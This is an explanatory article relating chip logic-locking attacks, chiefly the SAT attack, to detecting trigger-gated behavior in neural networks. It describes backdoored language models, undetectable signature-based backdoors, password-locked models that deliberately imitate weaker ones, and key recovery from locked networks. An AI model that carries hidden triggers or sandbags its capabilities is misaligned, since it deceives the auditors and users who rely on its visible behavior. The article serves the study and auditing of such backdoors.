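# What hardware logic locking research teaches about finding hidden key-gated behavior in neural networks

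## Locked circuits, backdoored networks and how they correspond

Logic locking protects the design of a computer chip. The designer adds inputs and logic to the circuit so that the chip computes its intended function only when those inputs carry a secret string of bits, called the key. Researchers have proposed such locks since 2008, and other researchers have kept breaking them. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, can similarly contain behavior that appears only when the input holds a secret trigger. Looking for such behavior in a network is much like examining a locked chip without its key, so the attacks on chips are worth knowing.

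Research on both logic locking and hidden behavior in neural networks has advanced through claims that were later refuted. Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, call the history of locks a game of cat and mouse, in which designers declare a scheme secure, someone breaks it, and a patched version follows. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe research on hidden behavior in networks the same way. The record on circuits is longer, and attackers have mostly won. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes tests in which existing attacks broke recent locks that don't rely on cryptography, with little computation.

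### Gates, netlists and key inputs

A digital circuit is built from gates, each of which takes one or more bits and outputs a single bit. An inverter flips its input. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they agree. A netlist lists a circuit's gates and the wires between them. If the circuit has no memory, the netlist determines its output for every input.

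The scheme that started the field, *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits", locks a netlist by cutting randomly chosen wires and inserting an XOR or XNOR key gate into each gap. Each key gate receives the wire's signal s and one bit k of the key. An XOR gate passes s unchanged when k = 0 and flips it when k = 1, and an XNOR gate does the reverse. Plaza and Markov explain in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* that the right key bit makes the gate act as a plain wire, while the wrong one introduces an unintended inversion.

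If the designer stopped there, an outsider could read the key from the gates, since every XOR would mean a 0 and every XNOR a 1. But an XNOR gate is equivalent to an XOR gate followed by an inverter. The designer can use standard Boolean equivalences to move that inverter forwards or backwards through the neighboring gates, then let the design software reorganize the logic around it. After that, an XOR gate may stand for either a 0 or a 1 in the key. *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes* (Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues, 2020) explains that the scheme's security depends on whether an outsider can tell an inverter that was in the original circuit from one added with the lock.

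Guessing the key is infeasible at realistic sizes. *Threats on Logic Locking*, by Azar, Kamali and colleagues, points out that a locked netlist with n key gates could represent any of 2ⁿ circuits, one per key. Even a small circuit with 20 ordinary inputs and 80 key gates has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of input and key to try.

A lock's corruption is the fraction of inputs on which a wrong key gives a wrong output. *Keynote*, a survey of the field by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues (2019), tabulates every output of a toy lock with three ordinary inputs and three key bits, whose correct key is 100. Each of the seven wrong keys gives a wrong output on at least four of the eight possible inputs, so the corruption is never below one half. The key 101, which differs from the correct key by one bit, is wrong on all eight. Later locks are deliberately designed to push corruption close to zero.

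Beerel and colleagues state what any lock has to deliver. Locking is a randomized procedure that takes a circuit C, with n input bits and m output bits, and returns two things: a locked circuit L, which has k additional input bits, and a key K of length k. The lock is correct if

L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X.

The locking procedure outputs the key rather than taking it as input, so the designer can fit the key to the circuit. The condition covers only the correct key, so a circuit that ignored its key inputs would satisfy it without protecting anything. Locking therefore also needs definitions of what a wrong key should do and what an outsider should be unable to learn.

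### What a foundry or a buyer can see

Designers lock chips because most of them do not manufacture their own. Chakraborty and colleagues count about 1,350 "fabless" companies, including Qualcomm and Broadcom, that design chips and pay a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung to make them. The foundry needs the full layout, so a dishonest one could make extra chips and sell them, copy the design, or insert a malicious change. If the design is locked, the extra chips are useless because the designer loads the key only after manufacture, into tamper-proof memory on each chip. This step is called activation.

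EPIC uses cryptography to protect activation. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, each chip generates its own public and private keys when it first powers up. The designer encrypts the locking key for that chip and signs the result, and the chip decrypts it internally. This protects the delivery of the key, but the key gates still take ordinary bits, and most attacks target those gates. Plaza and Markov also noticed that a locked chip fails the usual factory test, so activation had to happen at the foundry before testing, even though the lock was meant to guard against the foundry.

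A foundry can extract the whole locked netlist, key gates included, from the layout. A buyer has to reverse engineer the chip, which means taking it out of its package, stripping it layer by layer, photographing each layer and reconstructing the netlist from the images. The standard assumption is that neither party can read the key out of the memory. But anyone can buy an activated chip on the open market, feed it chosen inputs and record the correct outputs. Such a chip is called an oracle. Oracle-guided attacks use the locked netlist together with an oracle. *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) introduced the best known of these, the SAT attack. Oracle-less attacks use the netlist alone, so a foundry can mount one before any working chip has gone on sale.

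Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. Sisejkovic and colleagues argue that the oracle helps an attacker very little in practice. Someone who has an activated chip may be able to extract the key directly, even from tamper-proof memory, and then doesn't need a clever attack. Oracle-guided attacks also tend to need the chip's internal test wiring, which vendors close off or put behind authentication. Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude that only oracle-less attacks are realistic. The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues nonetheless includes the activated chip in its standard threat model, as does much of the literature on breaking locks.

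### Weights, backdoors and passwords

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right. A language model takes a text called the prompt, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces a continuation. A file of weights describes a network as completely as a netlist describes a circuit, but it is far harder to read because no one can look up the function of a single weight among billions, as they can for an XOR gate.

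A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behavior when a trigger is present and almost never otherwise. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel's 2013 work, which hid a malicious payload in a network's weights and activated it with a particular sequence of inputs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines backdoors for language models. The probability p(y|x) that the model answers prompt x with text y is given by a target distribution pᵗ if x contains the trigger T, and by a baseline distribution pᵇ otherwise. In one of the paper's test cases, the trigger is a five-token string and the target is a fixed hateful sentence. In another, the triggered model writes insecure code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless variety, in which the trigger makes models continue an English text in French or German.

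A trigger does not have to be a string. *You Are the Trigger* lists published cases in which the trigger is further training of the model, or a set of fragments scattered through a conversation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one trigger is an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, and a neutral question about the books does not activate the hidden behavior.

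Password-locked models are similar to backdoored models, and researchers build them deliberately. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. On programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion. They wanted to find out whether an examiner without the password could still elicit the better performance. They say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and that the capability is *hidden* from a particular party if that party does not know such a prompt. By this definition, the same capability can be hidden from an auditor but not from whoever chose the password.

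A password-locked model resembles a locked chip more closely than a backdoored model does. The chip and the password-locked model both perform well only when given the secret. A backdoored model behaves normally by default, and the secret triggers abnormal behavior.

### Three places for a key

A locked chip receives its key on dedicated inputs, separate from the data inputs, and the netlist shows where the key inputs lead.

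In a password-locked model, and in most of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues examine, the key is a fixed phrase in the prompt, with nothing to separate it from the surrounding text. Anyone who sees one triggered prompt and recognizes the phrase can reuse it.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is as accurate as promised, but the company keeps a "backdoor key" that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a checker can verify without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this version guarantees that an examiner who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find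 even one input on which they differ. It also guarantees that an outsider who has collected doctored applications still cannot doctor a new one.

### Matching the parts

Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023), in *TroLL*, make a similar comparison within hardware, between locks and hardware Trojans. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, with a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (its effect). They write that research on locks and Trojans had been mostly separate, although both introduce errors into a circuit only on particular inputs. For a lock, these are the inputs that a given wrong key corrupts, while for a Trojan they are the inputs that match the trigger.

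In their comparison, the trigger corresponds to the set of inputs for which a wrong key produces wrong outputs, and the correct key plays no part. The more obvious pairing of key with trigger is useful when the question is how to find a secret, while theirs is useful when the question is how often a hidden error shows. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) connects the two fields directly, reporting that a wrong key in a locked accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, can act as a backdoor in the network that the chip runs.

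The table below pairs locked circuits with backdoored networks. This extension from chips to neural networks is an analogy, not a result from Liu and colleagues.

| | Locked circuit | Network with key-gated behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | Netlist | Architecture and weights |
| Secret | Correct key K | Trigger or password |
| Where the secret enters | Separate key inputs | The ordinary input |
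| Behavior with the secret | The original function C | Backdoor: the planted behavior. Password lock: full capability |
| Behavior without it | Wrong outputs on some or many inputs | Backdoor: normal behavior. Password lock: imitation of a weaker model |
| Who holds the secret | The designer | Whoever planted the backdoor or chose the password |
| Who searches for it | The attacker: a dishonest foundry or buyer | The auditor: a developer, customer or outside examiner |
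| Example of the gated behavior | An activated chip | Usually none |
| Success for the searcher | A working key, or the circuit without its lock | A working trigger, or good evidence that there is one |

In circuit research, an honest party holds the secret and a thief searches for it, whereas with a backdoor, the suspect holds the secret and the searcher is protecting the public. An attack that breaks a lock is therefore a candidate method for auditors, and a proof that a lock withstands attack is discouraging for them. Security papers usually use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe how much an attacker can see, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean how much the user trying to detect a backdoor can see.

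### Where the match breaks down

An attacker on a locked circuit generally knows where the key goes in. Sisejkovic and colleagues list it among the field's accepted assumptions that the positions of the key inputs are public and only the bits are secret. The attacker can therefore hold the data fixed and vary the key, or fix two keys and look for data on which they disagree, and the SAT attack depends on that freedom. In a backdoored network, the trigger is mixed into ordinary input, and the auditor does not know its position, its length, or whether it is text at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, and at that size there are about 2⁷⁵ possible five-token strings.

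There are exceptions on both sides. Some locks for circuits with memory keep the chip in a scrambled state until it receives the right sequence of inputs, so the key is spread over time, much like a phrase. And part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger, a single token worked about half the time in the smallest model they tested, which has 270 million parameters. Fragments worked much less often in another family of models. An auditor may therefore succeed with an approximate trigger, but cannot rely on it.

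A chip's key stays fixed after activation, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be present in one prompt and missing from the next. The chip's memory supplies the same key bits from activation on, so the chip computes a single function of its data, L(K, X), for the rest of its life. A backdoored network produces both its normal and its triggered behavior with the same weights. This makes ordinary testing less effective at finding a backdoor. A chip under a wrong EPIC key fails the factory test, but the bank in Goldwasser's example can test its classifier on a held-out set of applications and find nothing wrong, because random spot checks miss inputs that are rare in the data. The closest hardware equivalent is a chip with a wrong key that spoils only one or a few inputs. Locks with that property exist, and they are the ones that Liu and colleagues compare with Trojans.

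An activated chip serves as an oracle because it displays the protected behavior on request. An auditor can run a suspect network on any prompt, but without the trigger the network returns its normal answers, so this access is no more an oracle than simulating the locked netlist under guessed keys. Sampling more or less at random is a poor substitute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports drawing 512 free generations from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor. Only one had anything to do with the hidden behavior, and it would not have activated the backdoor. An auditor of a password-locked model is better placed, at least when the hidden capability is a familiar one such as programming, because they can recognize or supply a correct solution without having seen that model produce one.

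Finally, whoever attacks a locked chip knows that it has a lock and that some key opens it, because the correctness condition guarantees one. Eliminating every wrong key therefore leaves a right one. The auditor of a network only suspects that there is a trigger. If a search finds nothing, the network may be clean, or the search may have missed the trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might always elicit it. A search can also produce false leads. In the Harry Potter test, a score meant to identify suspicious generations ranked the meaningless string "13427" highest.

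A hardware Trojan is more like a backdoor than a lock is, in that a designer who gets chips back from a foundry can only suspect that a Trojan is present. The designer has the original netlist but not the netlist of the manufactured chip. Liu and colleagues write that the finest manufacturing process at which anyone is publicly known to have recovered a whole chip's netlist is 14 nanometers, while the newest chips are at 3. Someone auditing a neural network has the opposite problem, because the weights fully describe the suspect network but there is usually no trusted original to compare it with.

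## How the SAT attack finds a key by querying a working chip

Guessing a key is hopeless at realistic lengths, and early papers on locking gave another reason to think it was secure. They argued that an attacker would have to find a key that makes the locked circuit match the original on every input, which is computationally hard. *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues, 2017) recounts this argument and points out that it assumes the attacker has a formula for the original circuit. The attacker has no such formula but can query an activated chip, so the difficulty in practice depends on how much each of the chip's outputs reveals about the key.

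### Reading one key bit at a time

The sensitization attack borrows a method from factory testing. A common manufacturing defect leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and testers look for inputs that make the defect visible at an output. Rajendran and colleagues applied this method to locks in 2012, according to Guin and Subramanyan's tutorial *Logic Locking* (2019). An unknown key bit, like a stuck wire, holds a fixed value that the right input will carry to an output. Where the signal passes through a gate, the attacker sets the gate's other input to 1 for an AND gate or 0 for an OR gate, so that the gate's output follows the signal.

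Standard test software can already find inputs that isolate the effect of a single key bit on the output. The attacker applies one to the activated chip, works out the key bit from the output, fills it in on the netlist and moves on to the next bit. If every bit can be isolated, an 80-bit key takes about 80 queries.

Designers responded by placing key gates so that they interfere with one another. Whenever an input makes an output depend on one unknown key bit, the output then also depends on another. This stops sensitization, but the outputs still give information about combinations of bits. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, locked an eight-bit adder with 24 key bits placed to interfere as much as possible. The correct outputs for eight random inputs left only one possible key.

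### Two copies with different keys

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik's 2015 attack uses a SAT solver to keep track of those combinations. A SAT solver is a program that finds values making a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. The attacker first turns the netlist into a formula, with one variable for each wire and a few short conditions for each gate. For an OR gate with inputs a and b and output d, the conditions are that d is 1 if a is 1, d is 1 if b is 1, and d is 0 if both inputs are 0. The formula's size grows in proportion to the circuit's. No known method solves every such formula quickly, but Guin and Subramanyan write that modern solvers regularly handle practical ones with millions of variables.

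The simplest way to use a solver is to record the chip's outputs on many random inputs and have the solver find a key that fits them all. Guin and Subramanyan describe two problems with this method. Some inputs give the same output under every remaining key, so querying them rules out no keys. Two keys can also agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next one, so the attacker doesn't know when to stop.

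The SAT attack solves both problems by choosing its inputs. The attacker writes two copies of the locked circuit L into one formula. The copies share the data input X but have separate keys, K₁ and K₂. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. The solver looks for values of X, K₁ and K₂ such that L(K₁, X) ≠ L(K₂, X). An X of this kind is a distinguishing input: two keys that are still possible give different outputs on it.
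2. The attacker applies X to the activated chip and records the correct output Y.
3. The attacker adds the conditions L(K₁, X) = Y and L(K₂, X) = Y to the formula, which excludes every key that gives a different output on X.
4. The loop repeats until the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains. The attacker then takes any key that meets all the recorded conditions.

The loop has to end because each query eliminates at least one key. The two keys the solver found produce different outputs on X, so at most one can match the chip.

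The key the attack returns must also be functionally correct. The designer's key K always survives, since it produces the same outputs as the chip. When the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains, it proves that all surviving keys give the same output on every input, including untried ones. So for any surviving key K′, L(K′, X) = L(K, X) = C(X) for every X, where C is the original circuit.

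K′ need not equal K bit for bit. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) gives the example of chained XOR key gates. If two are in a row on one wire, the keys 00 and 11 both work, because two inversions cancel.

A second group, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, arrived at much the same attack in the same year. In *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), they worked on chips whose gates are built so that a microscope can't reveal their type. Earlier work had suggested that reverse engineering such a chip takes time exponential in the number of disguised gates, but they did it within minutes. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) credits both groups with the attack on locks.

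### A lock with two key bits

Take a circuit that computes y = a AND b, and lock it with two XOR key gates:

y = ((a XOR k1) AND b) XOR k2

The correct key is k1 = 0, k2 = 0. The table gives the locked circuit's output for each key and input (a, b). The first row is also the activated chip's output.

| Key (k1, k2) | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
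| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the solver first returns the input (0,0), on which the keys (0,0) and (0,1) disagree. With b = 0, the AND gate outputs 0 whatever k1 is, so y equals k2. The chip outputs 0, which rules out both keys with k2 = 1.

The keys (0,0) and (1,0) remain. They agree on the input (1,0), so the solver won't return it. They disagree on (0,1), where the first key gives 0 and the second gives 1. The chip outputs 0, which rules out k1 = 1. Only one key is left, so no distinguishing input remains and the attack stops after two queries. The attacker never tried (1,1), but the key is guaranteed to give the correct output there too.

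The order of the queries doesn't matter here. If (0,1) comes first, the output equals k1 XOR k2, and the chip's 0 shows only that the two bits are equal. That rules out half the keys without determining either bit. The sensitization attack can't use this kind of partial information.

### What the attack broke in 2015

Subramanyan and colleagues tried their attack on 441 circuits locked with six schemes from the literature. They recovered a working key for 418 (95%) and found all six schemes vulnerable. They also described a partial version that recovers some of the key bits when the full attack doesn't finish. According to Guin and Subramanyan, the attack broke every lock then known for circuits without memory. A course handout from NTHU (2025), a university in Taiwan, lists three ways of placing key gates among the methods the attack made ineffective: at random, for interference, and so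 that wrong keys corrupt half the outputs. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo write that SAT attacks can reveal a key in seconds.

A small benchmark called c2670 resisted the attack best, even though the test set also included multipliers and a circuit for DES, an encryption standard. Guin and Subramanyan trace this to a wide tree of AND gates with key gates at its inputs. Such a tree outputs 1 for only one combination of its N inputs, so most queries eliminate a single key, and the attacker has to try about half of the 2ᴺ combinations on average. Designers later built point-function locks to produce this effect deliberately.

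### Many queries or hard ones

The attack's run time depends on how many queries it needs and how long the solver takes to find each query. For most locks in 2015, both were small. Zhong and Guin found that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the key, and that adding key gates sometimes reduces it. One reason is that a single output can give information about several key bits. If an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs must be 0, so the attacker learns separately about the key bits behind each input. In their example, with four data inputs and three key bits, the first query eliminates four of the eight keys and the third leaves only one.

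Other locks make each solver call harder. A designer can replace a gate with a lookup table, a small memory that stores an output for every combination of its inputs. The stored bits serve as the key, so the netlist no longer shows which function the gate computes, and the solver has to consider every function the table could hold. Each query also adds copies of the locked circuit to the formula. *An Efficient SAT-Attack Algorithm Against Logic Encryption* (Matsunaga and Yoshimura, 2019) attributes the very long run times of some attacks to this growth.

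Large lookup tables are much harder to break than small ones. Shamsi and colleagues replaced gates in a benchmark circuit, c432, with lookup tables of various sizes. The SAT attack broke four two-input tables in 0.02 seconds with 8 queries. It took only 2.58 seconds and 257 queries to break thirty-two six-input tables, which store 2,048 bits in total. In *Late Breaking Results*, Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024) inserted a single two-stage module with 14 inputs and 156 key bits. The ordinary SAT attack took 44 hours to break it on the circuit c3540. This lock has less than a tenth as many key bits as the thirty-two tables, so key length is a poor guide to how long the attack will take.

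Routing locks hide the wiring instead of the gates. The designer runs a group of wires through a network of switches, and the key sets the switches to control where each signal goes. Thornton notes that the designers of one such lock, InterLock, made its routing problem hard to split into parts. But a function can be easy to learn even when the formula describing it is hard to solve. McDaniel and colleagues (2024) studied InterLock and a similar lock, Full-Lock, and found that an attacker can infer what the hard-to-solve block does from a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the block's size.

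The last solver call can be the hardest, when the solver must prove that no distinguishing input remains. Zhong and Guin locked c6288, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, and found that the attack spent most of its time on this proof, even though the number of queries grew only linearly. The choice of solver matters too. *Benchmarking the Capabilities and Limitations of SAT Solvers in Defeating Obfuscation Schemes* (2018) warns that a solver that does best on many small problems may perform very badly on a larger one, or fail altogether. Surviving one solver for a day is therefore weaker evidence of a lock's security than it sounds.

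### Wrong keys that work together

Hu and colleagues show that an attacker can divide the inputs into groups, find a key that works for each group, and add a small selector circuit that switches between the keys depending on the input. This disproves what they call the one-key premise, the assumption made so far that the attacker needs one key that is right for every input.

They illustrate this with a point-function lock called SARLock, on a circuit with three inputs and three key bits. The correct key is 101, but when the first input bit is 0, the wrong keys 100, 110 and 111 also give correct outputs. Someone can combine one of these with another key that works when the first bit is 1 to make a fully working circuit without learning 101.

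Fixing N input bits splits the attack into 2ᴺ independent searches, which can run in parallel on separate processors. Each search is easier because fixing inputs simplifies the circuit and makes more keys count as correct. With a 12-bit SARLock key, the ordinary attack needed 4,095 queries, while each of 16 parallel searches needed 255. On c3540 with the 14-input module, the slowest of the 16 searches finished in under ten minutes, down from 44 hours. Across the eight circuits tested, the slowest search took up to 99.6% less time than the ordinary attack.

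The one exception was c5315, where the slowest search took about three times as long as the ordinary attack. On six of the eight circuits, though, the slowest search took less than a sixteenth of the ordinary attack's time, so splitting would have saved time even on a single processor.

### Counting the keys that remain

A failed or unfinished SAT attack doesn't reveal how close the attacker came to finding the key. Thornton (September 2026) measures this by counting exactly how many keys are still consistent with the queries made so far. He reports the count as a base-2 logarithm, so ten remaining bits means 1,024 remaining keys. A lock with a 64-bit key starts with 64 bits remaining.

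Thornton applied random queries, rather than queries chosen by a solver, to 70 published locked circuits with advertised key lengths of 32 to 256 bits. The queries revealed between 4.65 and 152.09 bits of each key. The largest loss was from a 256-bit lock on c5315, after 31 queries. For two locks on the multiplier c6288, 11 queries revealed the full 32-bit key and 23 revealed the full 64-bit key. The circuit affected the result more than the locking scheme did.

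The number of surviving keys can stop falling before only one is left. In one test, Thornton locked an eight-bit adder with 24 randomly placed key gates, and the number settled at 8,192. Those keys all make the circuit compute the same function, so 13 of the 24 bits added no protection. The SAT attack stops when all the surviving keys are equivalent. A number that only seems to have settled may still fall with more queries. One 32-bit lock on c432 still had 18.77 bits left after 120 random queries, but 3 bits after 1,233.

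Thornton also compared random queries with queries chosen by a solver. On another c432 lock, 11 chosen queries identified the key, while 11 random ones left more than 9,000 candidates. However, random queries take almost no effort, so an attacker can make more of them. On a lock for c1355, 100 random queries left two candidate keys, while 12 chosen ones left about 44.

For one family of locks, dozens of random queries ruled out no keys, which would also happen if the key had no effect on the circuit. A solver showed that the key did have an effect, on inputs too rare to hit by chance. On a version of c5315 with a 32-bit key, ten chosen queries removed 7.56 bits of uncertainty about the key, and the solver then proved that no query could remove more. The rarity of these inputs also made them hard for the solver to find. On a version of c1908, it took 35 minutes to find the first one.

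### What an auditor has instead

The SAT attack needs correct outputs for inputs the attacker chooses and a formula that a solver can handle. None of these papers applies it to a backdoored network, so we can only argue by analogy that it would help an auditor.

The attacker on a chip doesn't know which of many possible functions the chip computes, and uses the answer to each query to rule some of them out. An auditor can also query the suspect network freely, but already has the weights, which determine the network's function. The auditor still needs to find an input on which that function misbehaves, so the first step of the SAT attack, the search for an input with a particular property, would help most.

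It is hard to say what an auditor should search for in a neural network. The solver in a SAT attack looks for an input on which two keys give different outputs, and the working chip's output rules out at least one of them. An auditor could look for a phrase that changes the network's answer when added to a prompt, but almost any phrase does that to a language model, usually for good reason. To tell a suspicious change from an ordinary one, the auditor needs a standard of correct behavior. This might be a set of questions with known answers, a human judge, or an earlier version of the model that the auditor trusts.

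Chip testers have a trusted version of the circuit, which lets them use the SAT attack to look for manufacturing defects. In *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting the SAT Attack for Logic Locking*, Zhong and Guin (2022) model a stuck wire as a key gate, so that one key value gives the healthy circuit and the other the defective one. Any distinguishing input is a test for the defect. If the solver proves that there is none, the defect can't affect any output. On a standard set of benchmarks, they resolved every defect that commercial software had left undecided.

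Two versions of a language model are harder to compare because ordinary further training changes the answers to many prompts. Comparing answers can also fail completely, as it does against the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

The size of the formula is also a problem. A language model with 7 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it processes. The circuit c6288 performs a single 16-bit multiplication, and proving that no distinguishing input remained was already the slowest part of attacking it. Multiplying by a fixed weight is simpler than multiplying two unknown numbers, but a formula covering billions of these multiplications would still be thousands of times larger than the formulas Guin and Subramanyan report solvers handling.

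Without a usable formula, an auditor can still sample prompts, but sampling failed on Thornton's most resistant locks. Random queries to those locks gave no sign that the key did anything, and only the solver showed that it did. An auditor who samples prompts and finds nothing has no solver to check that result. Someone attacking a neural network that its owner deliberately locked is better off if they can query a working copy, because they then have the correct answers and lack only the formula.

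## Recovering the key of a locked neural network

A trained neural network, like a chip design, is expensive to make and easy to copy, so its owner has the same reason to lock it. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed a lock called HPNN ("hardware protected neural network") in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020). The owner publishes the network's weights, and authorized users run the network on a device with the secret key built in. In 2024, a group at Northwestern University recovered HPNN keys exactly by querying a working copy. This is the most direct transfer of an oracle-guided attack from circuits to neural networks.

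### A key made of signs

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias. In many networks, the total passes through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive otherwise.

HPNN selects some of the neurons in the network's hidden layers, which lie between input and output, and gives each one a key bit K. If the neuron has inputs x, weights a and bias b, the number that enters the ReLU is

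z = (−1)ᴷ (a·x + b).

The total is unchanged when K = 0 and its sign flips when K = 1, much as an XOR key gate passes or inverts a signal. EPIC locks a finished circuit, but an HPNN owner chooses the key first and trains the network with it, so the weights adapt to the key. Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorized use lowered accuracy by 73.22% to 80.17%, depending on the network and the dataset.

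Li (2023), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*, proves that flipping a locked neuron's key bit has the same effect as negating the neuron's weights and bias. The lock therefore hides only one sign per locked neuron, and the published file contains everything else.

For example, a neuron might have a single input x, weight 2 and bias −6. With K = 0, it outputs 2x − 6 when x is above 3 and zero below. With K = 1, it outputs 6 − 2x when x is below 3 and zero above. The output bends at x = 3 in both cases, so an attacker can locate the bend without the key. The attacker can then find the key bit by querying a working copy just above and just below 3 to see which side is flat.

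### One layer at a time

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole networks. The attacker has downloaded the architecture and all the weights and knows which neurons are locked. The attacker can't read the key from the hardware, but can run the unlocked model on any input and see its numerical score for each class. These are the usual assumptions for an oracle-guided attack on a chip. The attacker doesn't need any of the training data.

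The SAT attack looks for distinguishing inputs by solving a Boolean formula. Li and colleagues say that a ReLU network can't be written as such a formula, only as linear equations that mix integers with real numbers, and that solving these for the whole key at once is computationally infeasible. They divide the problem by layer instead. This works because the position of a neuron's bend depends on the key bits in earlier layers, but not on the neuron's own key bit or any later ones. Once the earlier layers are solved, the attacker treats each locked neuron as follows:

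1. On the downloaded copy, search along a random straight line through the space of inputs for a point where a·x + b is zero.
2. Compute a small step that increases this neuron's total and leaves every other total in the layer unchanged.
3. Query the working model at the point itself and one step to either side. If the output changes on the forward step, the key bit is 0. If it changes on the backward step, the key bit is 1.

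The method is closer to the sensitization attack on circuits than to the SAT attack, because it isolates one key bit and propagates that bit's effect to an output.

Sometimes no step changes only one total, because an earlier layer has fewer neurons than the current one or because too many neurons are inactive at the chosen point. For the remaining bits, the attacker replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and trains these numbers until the copy's outputs match the working model's on random inputs, then rounds each one to −1 or 1.

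Training can get some bits wrong, and one wrong bit would ruin the attack on later layers by putting their bends in the wrong places, so the attacker checks each layer before attacking the next. The attacker fills the recovered key bits into the downloaded copy, uses it to predict where the next layer's neurons should bend, and queries the working model around those points. Nearly all the predicted bends will be there if the key bits are right. A bend is very unlikely to turn up at a wrongly predicted point by chance, because the input space has so many dimensions. When the check fails, the attacker flips the bits that training was least sure of, first one at a time and then in larger groups, until the check succeeds. For the last hidden layer, which has no hidden layer after it, the attacker compares the two models' outputs directly.

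Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key, but the proof allows up to 2ⁿ checks for a layer with n key bits, so it doesn't show that the attack is fast. The proof also assumes that the check is never wrong, although a layer passes if a majority of the predicted bends appear.

### Exact keys, and wrong keys that hardly matter

Li and colleagues tested the attack on four image classifiers. A small fully connected network (MLP) and LeNet recognize handwritten digits, while an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. In the results table, accuracy with a wrong key is the average over 16 random keys, and "learning alone" means training all the key bits at once, without the attack's other steps.

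| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, correct key | Accuracy, wrong key | Bits recovered by learning alone | Queries, full attack | Seconds, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 156 | 0.18 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 252 | 0.25 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 444 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 1,166 | 6.48 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 1,262 | 7.49 |
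| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 1,464 | 10.02 |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 17,296 | 256 |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 28,096 | 347 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 122,744 | 1,247 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 12,864 | 954 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 18,912 | 1,445 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 95,808 | 6,705 |

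The full attack recovered every bit of every key. It needed 156 queries for the MLP's 32-bit key and 95,808 for the vision transformer's 196-bit key, which took under two hours. It used the most queries, 122,744, on the ResNet's 196-bit key. Learning alone recovered 54.6% of the transformer's 196 bits, compared with about half for random guessing.

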